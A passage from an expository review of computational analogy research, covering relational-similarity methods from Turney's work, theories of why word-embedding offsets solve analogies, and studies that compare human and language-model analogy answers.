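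The result was still weak. Squaring the correlation of 0.275 shows that one ranking accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. In choosing the best and worst examples, the network covered about 16% of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement with the workers. These figures suggest only that better examples of a relation have slightly more similar offsets, not that the offset is constant.

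Even that small agreement may not come entirely from the relation. The two words of a good example, such as bouquet:flower, often occur together, while those of a poor example may have little to do with each other. A measure of association such as PMI can therefore get a list's order partly right without measuring the relation itself. The reversed pairs in the set limit this effect.

### Counting the phrases that join two words

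An offset combines two separately learned vectors, each based on all the contexts of its word. A rival approach, older than word2vec, gives the pair its own vector, built from passages in which both words occur. For traffic:street, this vector reflects what writers say about traffic and streets together, regardless of whether traffic resembles water.

Turney and Littman started from 64 joining terms, including "of", "in the", "such as" and "instead of". They put each term between the two words of a pair, in both orders, to make 128 phrases, such as "traffic in the street" and "street in the traffic". They searched for each phrase on AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 100 billion words of English, and recorded x, the number of pages containing it. The pair's vector consists of the 128 values of log(x + 1). The logarithm stops a few very common phrases from dominating the cosine,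 and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

AltaVista found "traffic in the street" on 544 pages and "water in the riverbed" on 77. Adding one to each count and taking the natural logarithm gives 6.3 and 4.4, so both word pairs have a high value in the same position of their vectors. AltaVista found "street on traffic" on 7 pages and "riverbed on water" on none, which gives 2.1 and 0. The cosine over all 128 positions measures how closely two pairs agree in this way.

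| Option for traffic:street | Cosine |
|---|---|
| water:riverbed | 0.693 |
| car:garage | 0.688 |
| crop:harvest | 0.572 |
| pedestrians:feet | 0.497 |
| ship:gangplank | 0.319 |

The program correctly chose water:riverbed, but by a margin of only 0.005. Car:garage probably came so close because cars are in garages much as traffic is in streets, and short joining phrases give little information about whether something flows through a place or stays there.

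The margin between the first and second options was a useful sign of confidence. When Turney and Littman's program skipped every question with a margin below 0.11, it was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered, but it answered so few that it solved only 11.2% of the whole set.

When it did not skip questions for low confidence, the program got 176 of the 374 questions right, or 47.1%. Word embeddings scored about the same a decade later. The program could not answer five questions because none of the phrases for the question pair appeared on any page. In the harder test, where it ranked a pool of 369 answers, it put the official answer first 8.4% of the time and in the top ten 29.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% in the top ten for a random ranking.

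The main drawback of the pair-count method is that each word pair needs its own counts. The SAT experiment took 287,232 searches and about seventeen days, because the researchers waited five seconds between searches as a courtesy. A vocabulary of 82,000 words, like the one Mikolov and colleagues used, contains more than three billion pairs, most of which never occur together in a short phrase. The offset method can compute an offset for every pair, so it can answer completion questions, which pair counts can't do in practice.

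### Latent Relational Analysis

Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* improved the approach with a new program, Latent Relational Analysis, which finds its own joining patterns, smooths the counts, and tries synonyms of the words in each pair. Turney illustrates the steps with quart:volume, for which the right option is mile:distance.

The program first looks up the ten words most similar to *quart* and the ten most similar to *volume* in an automatically generated thesaurus, and swaps them into quart:volume one at a time. This gives 20 alternative pairs, such as gallon:volume and quart:profit. The program keeps the three pairs whose words occur together most often in phrases of up to five words. These are liter:volume, gallon:volume and pumping:volume, though the last makes less sense as an alternative.

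Next it collects every such phrase for every pair from about 50 billion words of web text, for example "quarts of volume" and "volume of milk in quarts". It turns each phrase into patterns by replacing some, all or none of the words in the middle with wild cards. Of the millions of resulting patterns, the program keeps the 4,000 that fit the most pairs. Counting each pattern with the pair's words in both orders gives 8,000 numbers per pair. Patterns that occur about equally often with every pair get a low weight, because they don't help distinguish relations. Singular value decomposition then compresses the 8,000 numbers to 300, which partly makes up for phrases that happen not to occur in the text.

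Each pair now has four versions, the original and three alternatives, so there are 16 cosines between the versions of quart:volume and those of mile:distance. The original pairs have a cosine of 0.525. The program drops every combination that scores lower than this, on the assumption that the synonym has changed the meaning, and averages the rest. Six combinations drop out, including all four with pumping:volume. The remaining ten average 0.677, and the highest is gallon:volume with mile:length, at 0.781. The next best option, friction:heat, gets 0.428. The gap between the two options is therefore 0.249, compared with 0.189 if only the original cosines are used.

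Latent Relational Analysis answered 210 of the 374 SAT questions correctly and skipped four. Its score of 56.1% is almost exactly the estimated average for students. FastText answered 24 fewer correctly, for a score of 49.7%. If the two scores were independent, the difference would be a little under two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain. The methods also learned from different texts, so the comparison isn't a clean test of modelling word pairs directly against using vector offsets. Still, Ushio and colleagues found in 2021 that none of the three embeddings matched Latent Relational Analysis, which dates from the mid-2000s.

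Turney (2008), in *A Uniform Approach to Analogies, Synonyms, Antonyms, and Associations*, used the same kind of pattern counts to train a classifier for each SAT question. The classifier had one positive example, the question pair, and one negative example, a randomly chosen pair from another question. Averaging ten such classifiers per question, each with a different negative example, gave a score of 52.1%.

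The same program answered 76.2% of the TOEFL synonym questions correctly by learning to tell pairs like levied:imposed from pairs like levied:believed. Köper and colleagues' word vectors scored 96.2% on those questions using only cosine similarity. The texts were different here as well, but the results are consistent with word vectors being good at recognising that two words are alike, and joining phrases being better at showing how two unlike words are related.

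### Analogies between whole systems

In some analogies, no single pair of words expresses the relation. When people compare the atom to the solar system, the sun corresponds to the nucleus, the planets to electrons, and gravity to electromagnetism. The sun is enormous and a nucleus is tiny, so the words don't match individually. The analogy still holds because the parts of both systems are related in the same way. The psychologist Dedre Gentner based structure-mapping theory on this idea in 1983, but programs that used the theory needed people to write out the relations by hand.

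Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, replaced the handwritten relations with pattern counts. The program receives two lists of terms, seven each on average, and has to match them one to one. A matching M pairs each term aᵢ in the first list with a term M(aᵢ) in the second, and its score is

score(M) = Σ_{i<j} sim(aᵢ:aⱼ, M(aᵢ):M(aⱼ)),

where sim is the relational similarity from a simplified version of Latent Relational Analysis. One part of the score for the atom is the similarity between sun:planet and nucleus:electron, and another is the similarity between planet:gravity and electron:electromagnetism. Seven terms can be matched in 5,040 ways and nine in 362,880, so the program simply tries them all. With two terms in each list, the score reduces to the similarity between the two pairs of an ordinary four-term analogy.

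Matching by word similarity instead adds up how alike each term is to its partner. Turney argues that the relational score benefits from coherence, because one mistake affects the rest. Swapping the partners of two terms in a list of seven changes 11 of the 21 parts of the relational score, but only two of the seven parts of the similarity score.

Turney tested both kinds of matching on 20 problems, ten from science and ten from everyday metaphors such as "argument is war". Twenty-two colleagues solved the same problems to check the intended answers.

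| Method | Terms matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Relational matching | 91.5% |
| People, on average | 87.6% |
| Word similarity with hand-made part-of-speech labels, best measure | 76.8% |
| Word similarity alone, best measure | 55.9% |
| Random matching | about 14% |

The last figure follows because a random matching gets one term right on average, however long the list is. The difference between the program and people could be due to chance. Relational matching scored clearly higher than word similarity, even though the part-of-speech labels gave word similarity an unfair advantage. Turney assigned the labels knowing the answers and made sure that matching terms had the same label.

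The program solved 15 of the 20 problems perfectly, including the atom problem, but when comparing a computer to a mind it got only 55.6% of the terms right, while people got 84.3%. Its task was also easier than finding an analogy from scratch, because someone had already chosen the terms and made sure that each had a partner, and some words, such as *attracts* and *revolves* in the atom problem, appear in both lists.

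In *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models*, Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2022) turned Turney's 20 problems and 45 new ones into a set of 449 completion questions called SCAN. Most of the new problems are metaphors that linguists have discussed, and three metaphor experts worked out which parts correspond. In a typical question, argument:war::debater:?, the answer is *combatant*. In other questions from the same metaphor, *claim* corresponds to *position* and *criticize* to *attack*.

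For the offset method to solve all of these, adding war − argument to the vector of any word about arguments would have to lead to that word's counterpart in war. Czinczoll and colleagues tested the method with GloVe vectors and scored its answers by mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is perfect.

| Questions | GloVe, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| BATS | 0.099 |
| SCAN, all | 0.022 |
| SCAN, science | 0.099 |
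| SCAN, metaphors | 0.006 |

The method scored 0.006 on metaphors, so it almost never found the counterpart. The earlier findings about closeness predict this, because *combatant* isn't a near neighbour of *debater*. The words in a metaphor also seldom occur together, so the text provides little direct evidence of the link. The overall score is close to the metaphor score because metaphors make up about five-sixths of the questions, judging from the three averages.

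The BATS score is oddly low, which makes the comparison less reliable. Mean reciprocal rank can never be lower than accuracy, and in other tests GloVe answered more than a quarter of the BATS questions correctly with the exclusion rule and 6% without it. The most likely explanation is that the program could return input words here. If so, all four scores are too low, and a better test would rerun both sets with the exclusion rule. The gap between science and metaphors would probably remain, because the same procedure produced both scores.

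*Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) used the same material for a yes-or-no task. It took every combination of two terms and their counterparts from each pair of systems, such as sun:planet::nucleus:electron, and the task was to judge whether the result was a true analogy. A baseline using fastText vectors was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, because it rejected every false analogy and 97% of the true ones. It accepted 13% of the true analogies from science but only 1% of those from metaphors.

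## Why text statistics produce consistent offsets

Skip-gram and GloVe learn only which words tend to occur near which others. Although neither is trained to solve analogies, their offsets for plurals or verb forms are far more consistent across word pairs than chance would allow. Most explanations start from the idea that some relations change which words occur nearby in much the same way for every pair.

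### Subtracting rows of a PMI table

Imagine a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word, and a PMI value in each cell. If p(w|a) is the probability that a word picked from near a is w, and p(w) is the overall probability of w, then

PMI(a, w) = log [p(w|a) / p(w)].

Subtracting the row for a from the row for b cancels p(w) and leaves

PMI(b, w) − PMI(a, w) = log [p(w|b) / p(w|a)].

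The offset b − a therefore shows how many times more often each context word occurs near b than near a. It equals d − c exactly when p(w|b)/p(w|a) = p(w|d)/p(w|c) for every context word w.

This example uses three context words and invented counts per 10,000 nearby words. The logarithms are base 2, so an increase of 1 means a doubling.

| Word | her | crown | walked | Row of PMI values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
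| All text | 40 | 1 | 10 | |
| man | 20 | 1 | 20 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| woman | 160 | 1 | 20 | (2, 0, 1) |
| king | 20 | 16 | 5 | (−1, 4, −1) |
| queen | 160 | 16 | 5 | (2, 4, −1) |

Both woman − man and queen − king are (3, 0, 0), because in each pair *her* is eight times as common near the female word as near the male word, and the other two columns don't change. The offsets match even though *king* and *man* occur near very different words. If *crown* occurred 32 times near *queen* instead of 16, queen − king would be (3, 1, 0), and its cosine with woman − man would fall to 0.95. A real table has tens of thousands of columns, and the ratios never match in all of them.

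Pennington and colleagues suggested in 2014 that ratios like these identify a relation. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the table exactly.

### From the table to short vectors

Skip-gram never builds such a table, but Levy and Goldberg showed in another paper from 2014 that its training aims at one. Suppose a word and a context word are true neighbours n times in the text, and the program draws them as a false pair m times. If x is the dot product of their two vectors, training tries to increase

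n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x),

which is largest when σ(x) = n/(n + m), or x = log(n/m). The program draws k false neighbours for every true one, so m is k times the number of meetings expected by chance. Training therefore pushes the dot product towards PMI − log k. The log k is the same in every cell and disappears when one row is subtracted from another.

In GloVe, the constants fitted for each word complicate this. Subtracting the rows for a and b gives the logarithm of the probability ratio, plus a number that depends on the two words' constants. Equal ratios then give equal offsets only if that number is also the same for both pairs. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, suspect that this extra freedom may weaken analogies in GloVe.

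The result about skip-gram holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. With 10,000 words, the table has 100 million cells, but 200-dimensional vectors for each word and each context word contain only four million numbers. Some of the table's information must therefore be lost, and the theories differ mainly in how they treat this loss.

### A slowly changing topic

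*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) treats text as the output of a random process. A topic vector t drifts a little after each word, and each word's chance of coming next is proportional to exp(t · w), where w is that word's vector. Neighbouring words come from almost the same topic, so two words often occur together when their vectors point the same way.

Suppose also that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Averaging over all topics then gives, for vectors with d dimensions and some constant Z,

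log p(w, w′) ≈ |w + w′|²/2d − 2 log Z and log p(w) ≈ |w|²/2d − log Z.

PMI is the log probability that two words occur together minus the log probability of each word. The constants cancel, leaving w · w′/d. This gives a reason why vectors with few dimensions would approximate PMI, which the argument about unlimited dimensions does not.

Arora and colleagues note that the approximation's error seems to be larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question, which could in principle make every answer wrong. They argue that this doesn't happen because each short vector has to fit thousands of context words at once, so much of the error averages out when the vectors are evenly spread.

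The theory's weak point is its assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. Arora and colleagues found that their vectors met this condition fairly well, but Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which skip-gram vectors generally did not. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds that if vectors were evenly spread, every dimension would account for an equal share of the PMI table, whereas in real text the shares vary widely. The theory also uses the same vector for a word whether it is the target or a neighbour. Allen and Hospedales object that such vectors could not reproduce a typical PMI table, however many dimensions they had.

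### Equal sides of a parallelogram

Ethayarajh and colleagues don't need evenly spread vectors, but they do assume that the vectors reproduce the table exactly. They also assume that a word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by a fixed number, and that every word is equally likely to occur near itself. The squared distance between two word vectors, |x − y|² = x·x + y·y − 2x·y, then consists entirely of PMI values. It falls steadily as the following quantity rises:

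csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

csPMI stands for co-occurrence shifted PMI. Four points form a parallelogram when opposite sides are equally long and all four points lie in one plane, so an analogy a:b::c:d holds exactly when csPMI(a, b) = csPMI(c, d), csPMI(a, c) = csPMI(b, d), and the four words' rows in the table lie in one plane. Fournier and Dunbar think the last condition is unlikely to hold because real offsets are far from parallel.

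The theory implies that word counts alone can predict where the offset method should do worse. If the pairs in a relation have very different csPMI values, their offsets have different lengths, and accuracy should be lower. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with the 14 Google categories and found a correlation of −0.70 between a category's accuracy and the variance of its csPMI values. Capitals of common countries had the lowest variance (0.35) and an accuracy of 95.4%. Currencies had the highest (4.01) and an accuracy of 9.2%.

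The same numbers may have a simpler explanation, which is that common pairs get better vectors. A country and its currency typically occur together only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with more than 3,400 times for a common country and its capital. Across the 14 categories, how often the pairs occur together predicts the order of accuracies exactly as well as variance does, with rank correlations of 0.71 and −0.71. The correlation with variance therefore can't show whether this explanation is right or the csPMI condition matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues would accept part of this, because they found that dot products are noisier for rare pairs and gave that as a reason for the failure on currencies. For randomly chosen word pairs, the correlation between distance and csPMI had the predicted sign but was only 0.50.

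### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales explain analogies through paraphrase. They say *king* paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words that occur near *king* are distributed like the words that occur near *man* and *royal* together. One set can paraphrase another in the same way. They argue that man:woman::king:queen holds when {woman, king} paraphrases {man, queen}, meaning that the words near *woman* and *king* together are distributed like the words near *man* and *queen* together.

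The link to vectors takes one step. If two words occur independently of each other, both in the text as a whole and near any given context word w, then

log [p(w | both words) / p(w)] = PMI(first word, w) + PMI(second word, w).

In the invented table, the rows for *woman* and *king* add up to (1, 4, 0), and so do the rows for *man* and *queen*. When two pairs of words have the same surroundings like this, woman + king = man + queen, which rearranges to the usual formula, king − man + woman = queen.

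Real words aren't independent, so the full equation has error terms. One measures how far the two sets are from being paraphrases, and the others measure the dependence between the words within each set. The dependence errors can cancel if *woman* and *king* depend on each other about as much as *man* and *queen* do. The theory also assumes that adding rows of the table approximately corresponds to adding word vectors, and that the text is large enough for every set of words the theory considers to occur together somewhere in it.

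Fournier and Dunbar checked these conditions in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. They trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with settings that kept it close to a direct factorisation of the PMI table. They found the assumption about adding rows plausible. For the 10,000 most common words, the vectors the theory derives from the table had an average correlation of 0.64 with the trained vectors, and the correlation for *king* was 0.83.

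The paraphrases did worse, with only 16% of the word sets that the theory requires for BATS, such as {king, woman}, ever appearing together within a window of five words. Vectors trained on the same text with the same window still solved BATS analogies about as well as expected.

For the sets that did occur, the paraphrase error was roughly three to nine times smaller than the dependence errors. Fournier and Dunbar then tested whether it was small enough to identify the right answer. They ranked the 100 million possible pairs of common words by how closely each one paraphrased a set such as {woman, king}. If the theory explained the successes, {man, queen} should have been near the top. For almost every relation, the correct pair's average rank was in the millions, and the best average was about 727,000th.

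A rank of 727,000 out of 100 million is in the closest one per cent, so correct sets are better paraphrases than most random ones. The estimates are poor, because two words that occur together only a handful of times have just a few dozen neighbours between them, and nearly every context word is missing by chance. Correct sets might rank higher in a much larger text, but the theory still wouldn't explain these particular vectors, which solved analogies without one. The algebra of Allen and Hospedales is sound, but it doesn't explain why the errors should be small.

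### Words as lists of attributes

In Korchinski and colleagues' model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female, coded as +1 or −1. This extends the 1973 cube of son, daughter, uncle and aunt to more dimensions. Each attribute independently affects how often words occur together. In the simplest version, an attribute of strength s multiplies the frequency with which two words occur together by 1 + s if they have the same value for it, and by 1 − s if they differ.

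With two attributes, let x and y be the values for one word and x′ and y′ those for another. The ratio M of their actual meetings to those expected by chance is

M = (1 + s₁xx′)(1 + s₂yy′) = 1 + s₁xx′ + s₂yy′ + s₁s₂(xy)(x′y′).

Each term multiplies a property of one word by the same property of the other, so the dot products of vectors with the four components 1, √s₁x, √s₂y and √(s₁s₂)xy give M. The table shows these vectors for a royalty attribute of strength 0.64 and a sex attribute of strength 0.25.

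| Word | Constant | Royalty | Sex | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The sizes of the four terms (1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.16) are proportional to the eigenvalues of the table, which measure how much of it each dimension accounts for. The full list of eigenvalues is the table's spectrum. A program that builds short vectors keeps the dimensions with the largest eigenvalues. With two dimensions, *man* and *woman* have the same vector, and so do *king* and *queen*, because neither dimension encodes sex. With three, woman − man + king is exactly *queen*. With all four, it is (1, 0.8, 0.5, −1.2), which is closer to *king* (distance 1.28) than to *queen* (1.60), so the analogy fails.

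Taking the logarithm removes the product terms, because log M is a sum with a separate part for each attribute. With d attributes, the table of logarithms has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and changing one attribute always produces the same offset. In the model, this is why PMI supports analogies better than the raw ratios do.

In the raw table, how well analogies work depends on the order of the eigenvalues. If all the attributes are about equally weak, their dimensions come first and the harmful products come later. If strengths vary, the product of two strong attributes (0.64 × 0.64 is about 0.41) comes before a weak attribute of strength 0.25, so vectors long enough to include the weak attribute also include the harmful product.

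Simulations with eight attributes, and so 256 possible words, agreed with this. Vectors made from the logarithms solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions, however much the strengths varied. Vectors made from the raw ratios improved as dimensions were added, but then got worse when the strengths varied widely.

Korchinski and colleagues compared the model with co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words from Wikipedia. The eigenvalues of the raw Wikipedia table were spread broadly, as in simulations with varied strengths. On the Google questions, different categories reached their best accuracy at different numbers of dimensions. Accuracy was higher with logarithms than with raw ratios, and with logarithms it levelled off at high dimensions, although the Wikipedia data contain noise that the simplest model lacks.

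With 12 attributes, the model has 4,096 possible words, but real vocabularies don't contain every combination of attributes. Accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions when only a random 15% of the words were kept and noise was added to the counts. Noise reduces accuracy mainly when the vectors are long enough to include many dimensions that are mostly noise.

The model assumes the regularity in the text. Because its attributes are independent, p(w|king)/p(w|queen) equals p(w|man)/p(w|woman) for every w. The model therefore explains how a regular pattern in the text survives compression, noise and missing words, but not why English has the pattern. Korchinski and colleagues also mention words with several senses, such as *bank*, and attributes that depend on other attributes, neither of which fits a list of independent yes-or-no values.

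### Removing the examples from the text

In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos tested whether vectors learn the link between words such as *king* and *queen* from sentences that mention both. They removed from the training text the places where the two words of a pair occur together. According to Korchinski and colleagues, the analogies held even when they did this for every pair of a relation.

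The derivation from PMI rows suggests that an offset should depend little on how often the two words appear together. The offset from *king* to *queen* depends on how differently the two words co-occur with *her*, *throne* and thousands of other context words, while their co-occurrence with each other fills only a few cells. In the model with eight attributes, removing the co-occurrences of every pair that differs only in sex changes 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. Korchinski and colleagues made the same change to their Wikipedia table, one category at a time, and accuracy hardly fell.

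This result is harder to reconcile with the csPMI account, which computes the length of an offset from how often its two words occur together. If the words in each pair never occur together, csPMI is minus infinity for every pair and the theorem no longer applies. The analogies evidently don't depend on the condition the theorem describes.

### What training learns first

The PMI theories describe where training would end with unlimited dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out where it ends with a limited number. They replaced skip-gram's training objective with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and evened out the weight that different word pairs receive. Training then amounts to fitting the dot products to a slightly different table. For a pair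 that occurs r times as often as by chance, the entry is

2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

At twice the chance rate this is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). For word pairs that never occur together it is −2, while their PMI is minus infinity. This difference greatly affects accuracy on the Google questions. Karkada and colleagues used two billion words of Wikipedia, 200 dimensions and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which covers about half of the question set.

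| How the vectors were made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 68.0% |
| Training on the approximate objective | 65.1% |
| Direct compression of the new table | 66.3% |
| Direct compression of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct compression of PMI | 8.4% |

Compressing the PMI table directly gives the worst vectors by far, even though the table should support analogies best. Ordinary compression minimises the squared error over all cells, and the largest errors come from word pairs that rarely or never occur together. Most of the available dimensions therefore go to fitting those cells, which carry little information about meaning. Korchinski and colleagues avoided this by adding 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so that no cell could fall below about −4.6.

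If the vectors start very small, training on the approximate objective learns one dimension at a time, beginning with the one with the largest eigenvalue. The time each dimension takes is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Skip-gram followed nearly the same course. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first three dimensions suggested biography, government and geography. By the hundredth dimension, the closest words had nothing obvious in common.

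This order doesn't hold for all language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats concepts as the principal components of the training text's statistics. It shows that, with a suitable weighting, a simplified next-word predictor learns all the components at once. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves a related problem for networks with several layers, covering the changes during training as well as the final result.

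Karkada and colleagues also found that the offsets within each Google category behave like one shared vector plus random noise that differs from pair to pair. For pairs like went:going, the shared vector consists mostly of a few strong dimensions, many of them connected with history or change over time. As training adds dimensions, the shared part at first grows faster than the noise. Later dimensions contribute mostly noise, so the offsets agree less and less. Categories in which the shared part reached the highest peak relative to the noise also had the highest accuracy.

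Accuracy on the standard test often stays high even after added dimensions have weakened the measured agreement between offsets. One reason, according to Karkada and colleagues, is that the added dimensions also push all the other words further apart. The computed point for France:Paris::Japan:? ends up further from *Tokyo*, but fewer competing words are nearby.

Additive structure also appears outside word embeddings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained models on short sequences of digits and tested analogies such as ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩. The right sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time. The paper's explanation resembles the attribute model. If a sequence's vector is a sum of parts, one for each digit in its position, then replacing one digit with another in a given position always adds the same offset.

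### Predictions and failures

Under all these accounts, a relation should produce a consistent offset when going from a to b multiplies each context word's frequency by a factor that hardly depends on a. Both words must also be common enough for the counts to be reliable. This would explain why analogies work for inflection and for male and female word pairs but fail for currencies, whose names are rare in most text.

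The attribute model can also explain why opposites fail. *Up* and *down* may differ in a single attribute, and so may *hot* and *cold*, but the attribute is different for each pair, so the pairs share no offset. Synonyms differ in hardly any attributes, so their offsets are mostly noise. An engine isn't a car with one attribute changed, so there is no reason to expect part-whole pairs to share an offset either. The measured agreement between offsets is close to chance for these relations and highest for inflection.

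Word formation fits the theories less well. Turning *same* into *sameness* changes an adjective into a noun, which should change the neighbouring words in a regular way, yet the offset method solves few such questions. The offsets for word formation do agree better than chance, but the theories don't predict that the method would benefit so little from this agreement.

The theories also fail to predict some successes. City and state pairs have one of the highest csPMI variances in the Google set, yet Ethayarajh and colleagues' vectors answered 74.4% of these questions correctly. The theories explain only the part of a score that comes from a shared offset, not the part that comes from the closeness of c and d.

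## What the scores say about reasoning in people and language models

Rumelhart and Abrahamson meant the parallelogram as a theory of how people solve analogies, but their experiments tested it only on a small set of animals. With word embeddings, psychologists can test it on most of the vocabulary and check whether people, like the offset method, find many of their answers simply because those answers are close to c.

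### How people complete analogies

For *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths recruited 486 people to complete analogies such as answer:riddle::key:? and lateness:hurry::tiredness:?, and collected about 30 answers to each of 858 questions. On average, 47% to 55% of respondents gave a question's most common answer, depending on which earlier study the question came from. An average person would therefore score about 50% on a completion test that accepted only that answer. The Google set and BATS were published without human scores, so a program that gets 30% on BATS may be closer to human performance than it seems.

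Peterson and colleagues then used word2vec and GloVe vectors to rank the whole vocabulary for each question, and checked how high people's answers ranked. They compared the offset method with ranking words by their similarity to c alone. They also tried a rule that the psychologists Sadler and Shoben proposed in 1993. Under this rule, the answer should be near c if a is closer to b than to c, and near b otherwise.

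Similarity to c did best overall. When it and the offset method ranked a human answer differently, similarity to c ranked the answer higher 56.8% of the time with GloVe and 53.9% with word2vec. The offset method did slightly better on the most common answer to each question, but the difference could be due to chance.

The vectors did not come close to reproducing people's answers. *Parallelograms revisited* reports that GloVe's first response matched about 80% of those answers, which can't be right. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same vectors and answers, the offset method's first choice matched 4.8% of the human answers, and its first ten choices included 22.4%. The top 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 2,200 words, was needed to cover 78%, so the 80% probably refers to a list of roughly that length.

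Similarity may have done well because it is easier to judge than a relation. Peterson and colleagues point out that people who feel rushed or confused may settle for a word close to c. They therefore ran a second experiment in which participants saw two complete word pairs and rated from 1 to 7 how similar the relations in them were. The researchers kept the ratings of 665 people and compared them with the cosine between the two pairs' offsets.

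The cosine between offsets predicted the ratings best for people and their tools, as in farmer:tractor. It failed completely for synonyms, for opposites, and for pairs such as harmony:discordant, in which the second word names something the first lacks. In word embeddings, the offsets of synonyms and opposites are hardly consistent from pair to pair, so the vectors contain little information that could match people's judgments of these relations. The distance between offsets predicted ratings for opposites slightly better than the cosine did, but no single measure worked for every relation.

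### Ratings that depend on order

The cosine between two offsets is the same whichever word pair comes first, but people's ratings sometimes change with the order. Peterson and colleagues showed people 500 combinations of two word pairs and collected about 50 ratings for each order. The two orders produced significantly different ratings in 75 combinations, when chance would produce about 25. People who saw angry:smile before exhausted:run gave an average rating of 4.76, and those who saw the reverse order gave 2.36. This is probably because angry:smile suggests something an angry person doesn't want to do, and an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Seeing exhausted:run first suggests that running causes exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger.

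People's ratings can also break a basic rule of geometry. If the angle between one offset and a second is 30 degrees, and the angle between the second and a third is also 30 degrees, then the first and third are at most 60 degrees apart. Yet people rate nurse:patient::mother:baby and mother:baby::frog:tadpole as good analogies, but not nurse:patient::frog:tadpole.

To test such cases, Peterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity s falls with distance d as s = e^(−d). Under that assumption, the similarity of the outer two pairs must be at least the product of the other two similarities. If those are 0.9 and 0.8, for example, it must be at least 0.72. Nine of their 12 sets of three word pairs clearly broke this limit.

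They chose these sets because they expected violations, so the result doesn't show how common violations are. The limit also matters less for real embeddings than it seems to. Even inflection offsets are typically about 73 degrees apart, so after two such steps the outer offsets could be about 146 degrees apart, which is almost opposite.

A more serious problem for the parallelogram model is that mother:baby contains two relations, carer to cared-for and adult to young. People use whichever one fits the other pair, but a static embedding has only one offset for mother:baby. Peterson and colleagues accept that a parallelogram built from vectors that change with context might avoid this problem.

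### Six language models on the same questions

If people are poor at producing analogies but good at recognising them, their written answers would be a bad test of the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues examined this possibility by giving 846 of the same questions to six language models released in 2025. They ran four wordings of each question ten times each, so every model gave 40 answers per question.

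They then recruited 390 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the relation between c and d in completed analogies matched the one between a and b. The ratings covered 4,048 analogies made from the SemEval questions, which make up 588 of the 846 questions. The answers came from the people in the 2020 study and from the models, and the researchers left out any answer that only one person or one model had given.

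The table shows how much higher the average ratings of the models' answers were than those of people's answers.

| Model | All answers | Most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.18 | No significant difference |
| o4-mini | 0.17 | No significant difference |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.13 | No significant difference |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.08 | −0.08 |
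| Qwen3-32B | 0.01, not significant | −0.10 |

Even the models' largest advantage is less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and it disappears when only the most common answer to each question counts. The models did better on average because people gave more weak answers. The most common answer made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of people's. Part of that difference arises because Liu and colleagues limited the four open models to the most probable words, up to a combined probability of 90%, which cuts off unusual answers.

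The models also gave some answers that people missed. Of 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 were rated higher than the best human answer to the same question. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, *shock* scored 6.38, and the best human answer, *chaos*, scored 5.62. Each analogy had only eight to ten raters, so some of these higher ratings must be due to chance.

People and models sometimes gave different answers because they interpreted the relation differently. For diary:person::biography:?, people answered *author*, since a person writes a diary, and models answered *subject*, since a diary is about a person. Both readings are reasonable. Liu and colleagues suspect that raters favour the more obvious reading of a relation. If so, the ratings aren't a neutral measure of quality.

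### Describing a good analogy and finding one

Liu and colleagues investigated why raters preferred some answers. They related the rating gap between models and people on each question to the gaps in several properties of the answers, measured with GloVe vectors and a table of word frequencies. The result for each property is a standardised coefficient, the change in the rating gap, in standard deviations, when the gap in that property increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

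| Property of the answers | All answers | Most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the offsets a to b and c to d | 0.205 | 0.189 |
| Similarity to c | −0.097 | −0.141 |
| Word frequency | about −0.19 | −0.173 |

When the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, raters tended to prefer the models' answers. Closeness to c did not raise the ratings and, if anything, lowered them slightly. Raters also preferred rarer words, but the parallelogram effect remained after allowing for this.

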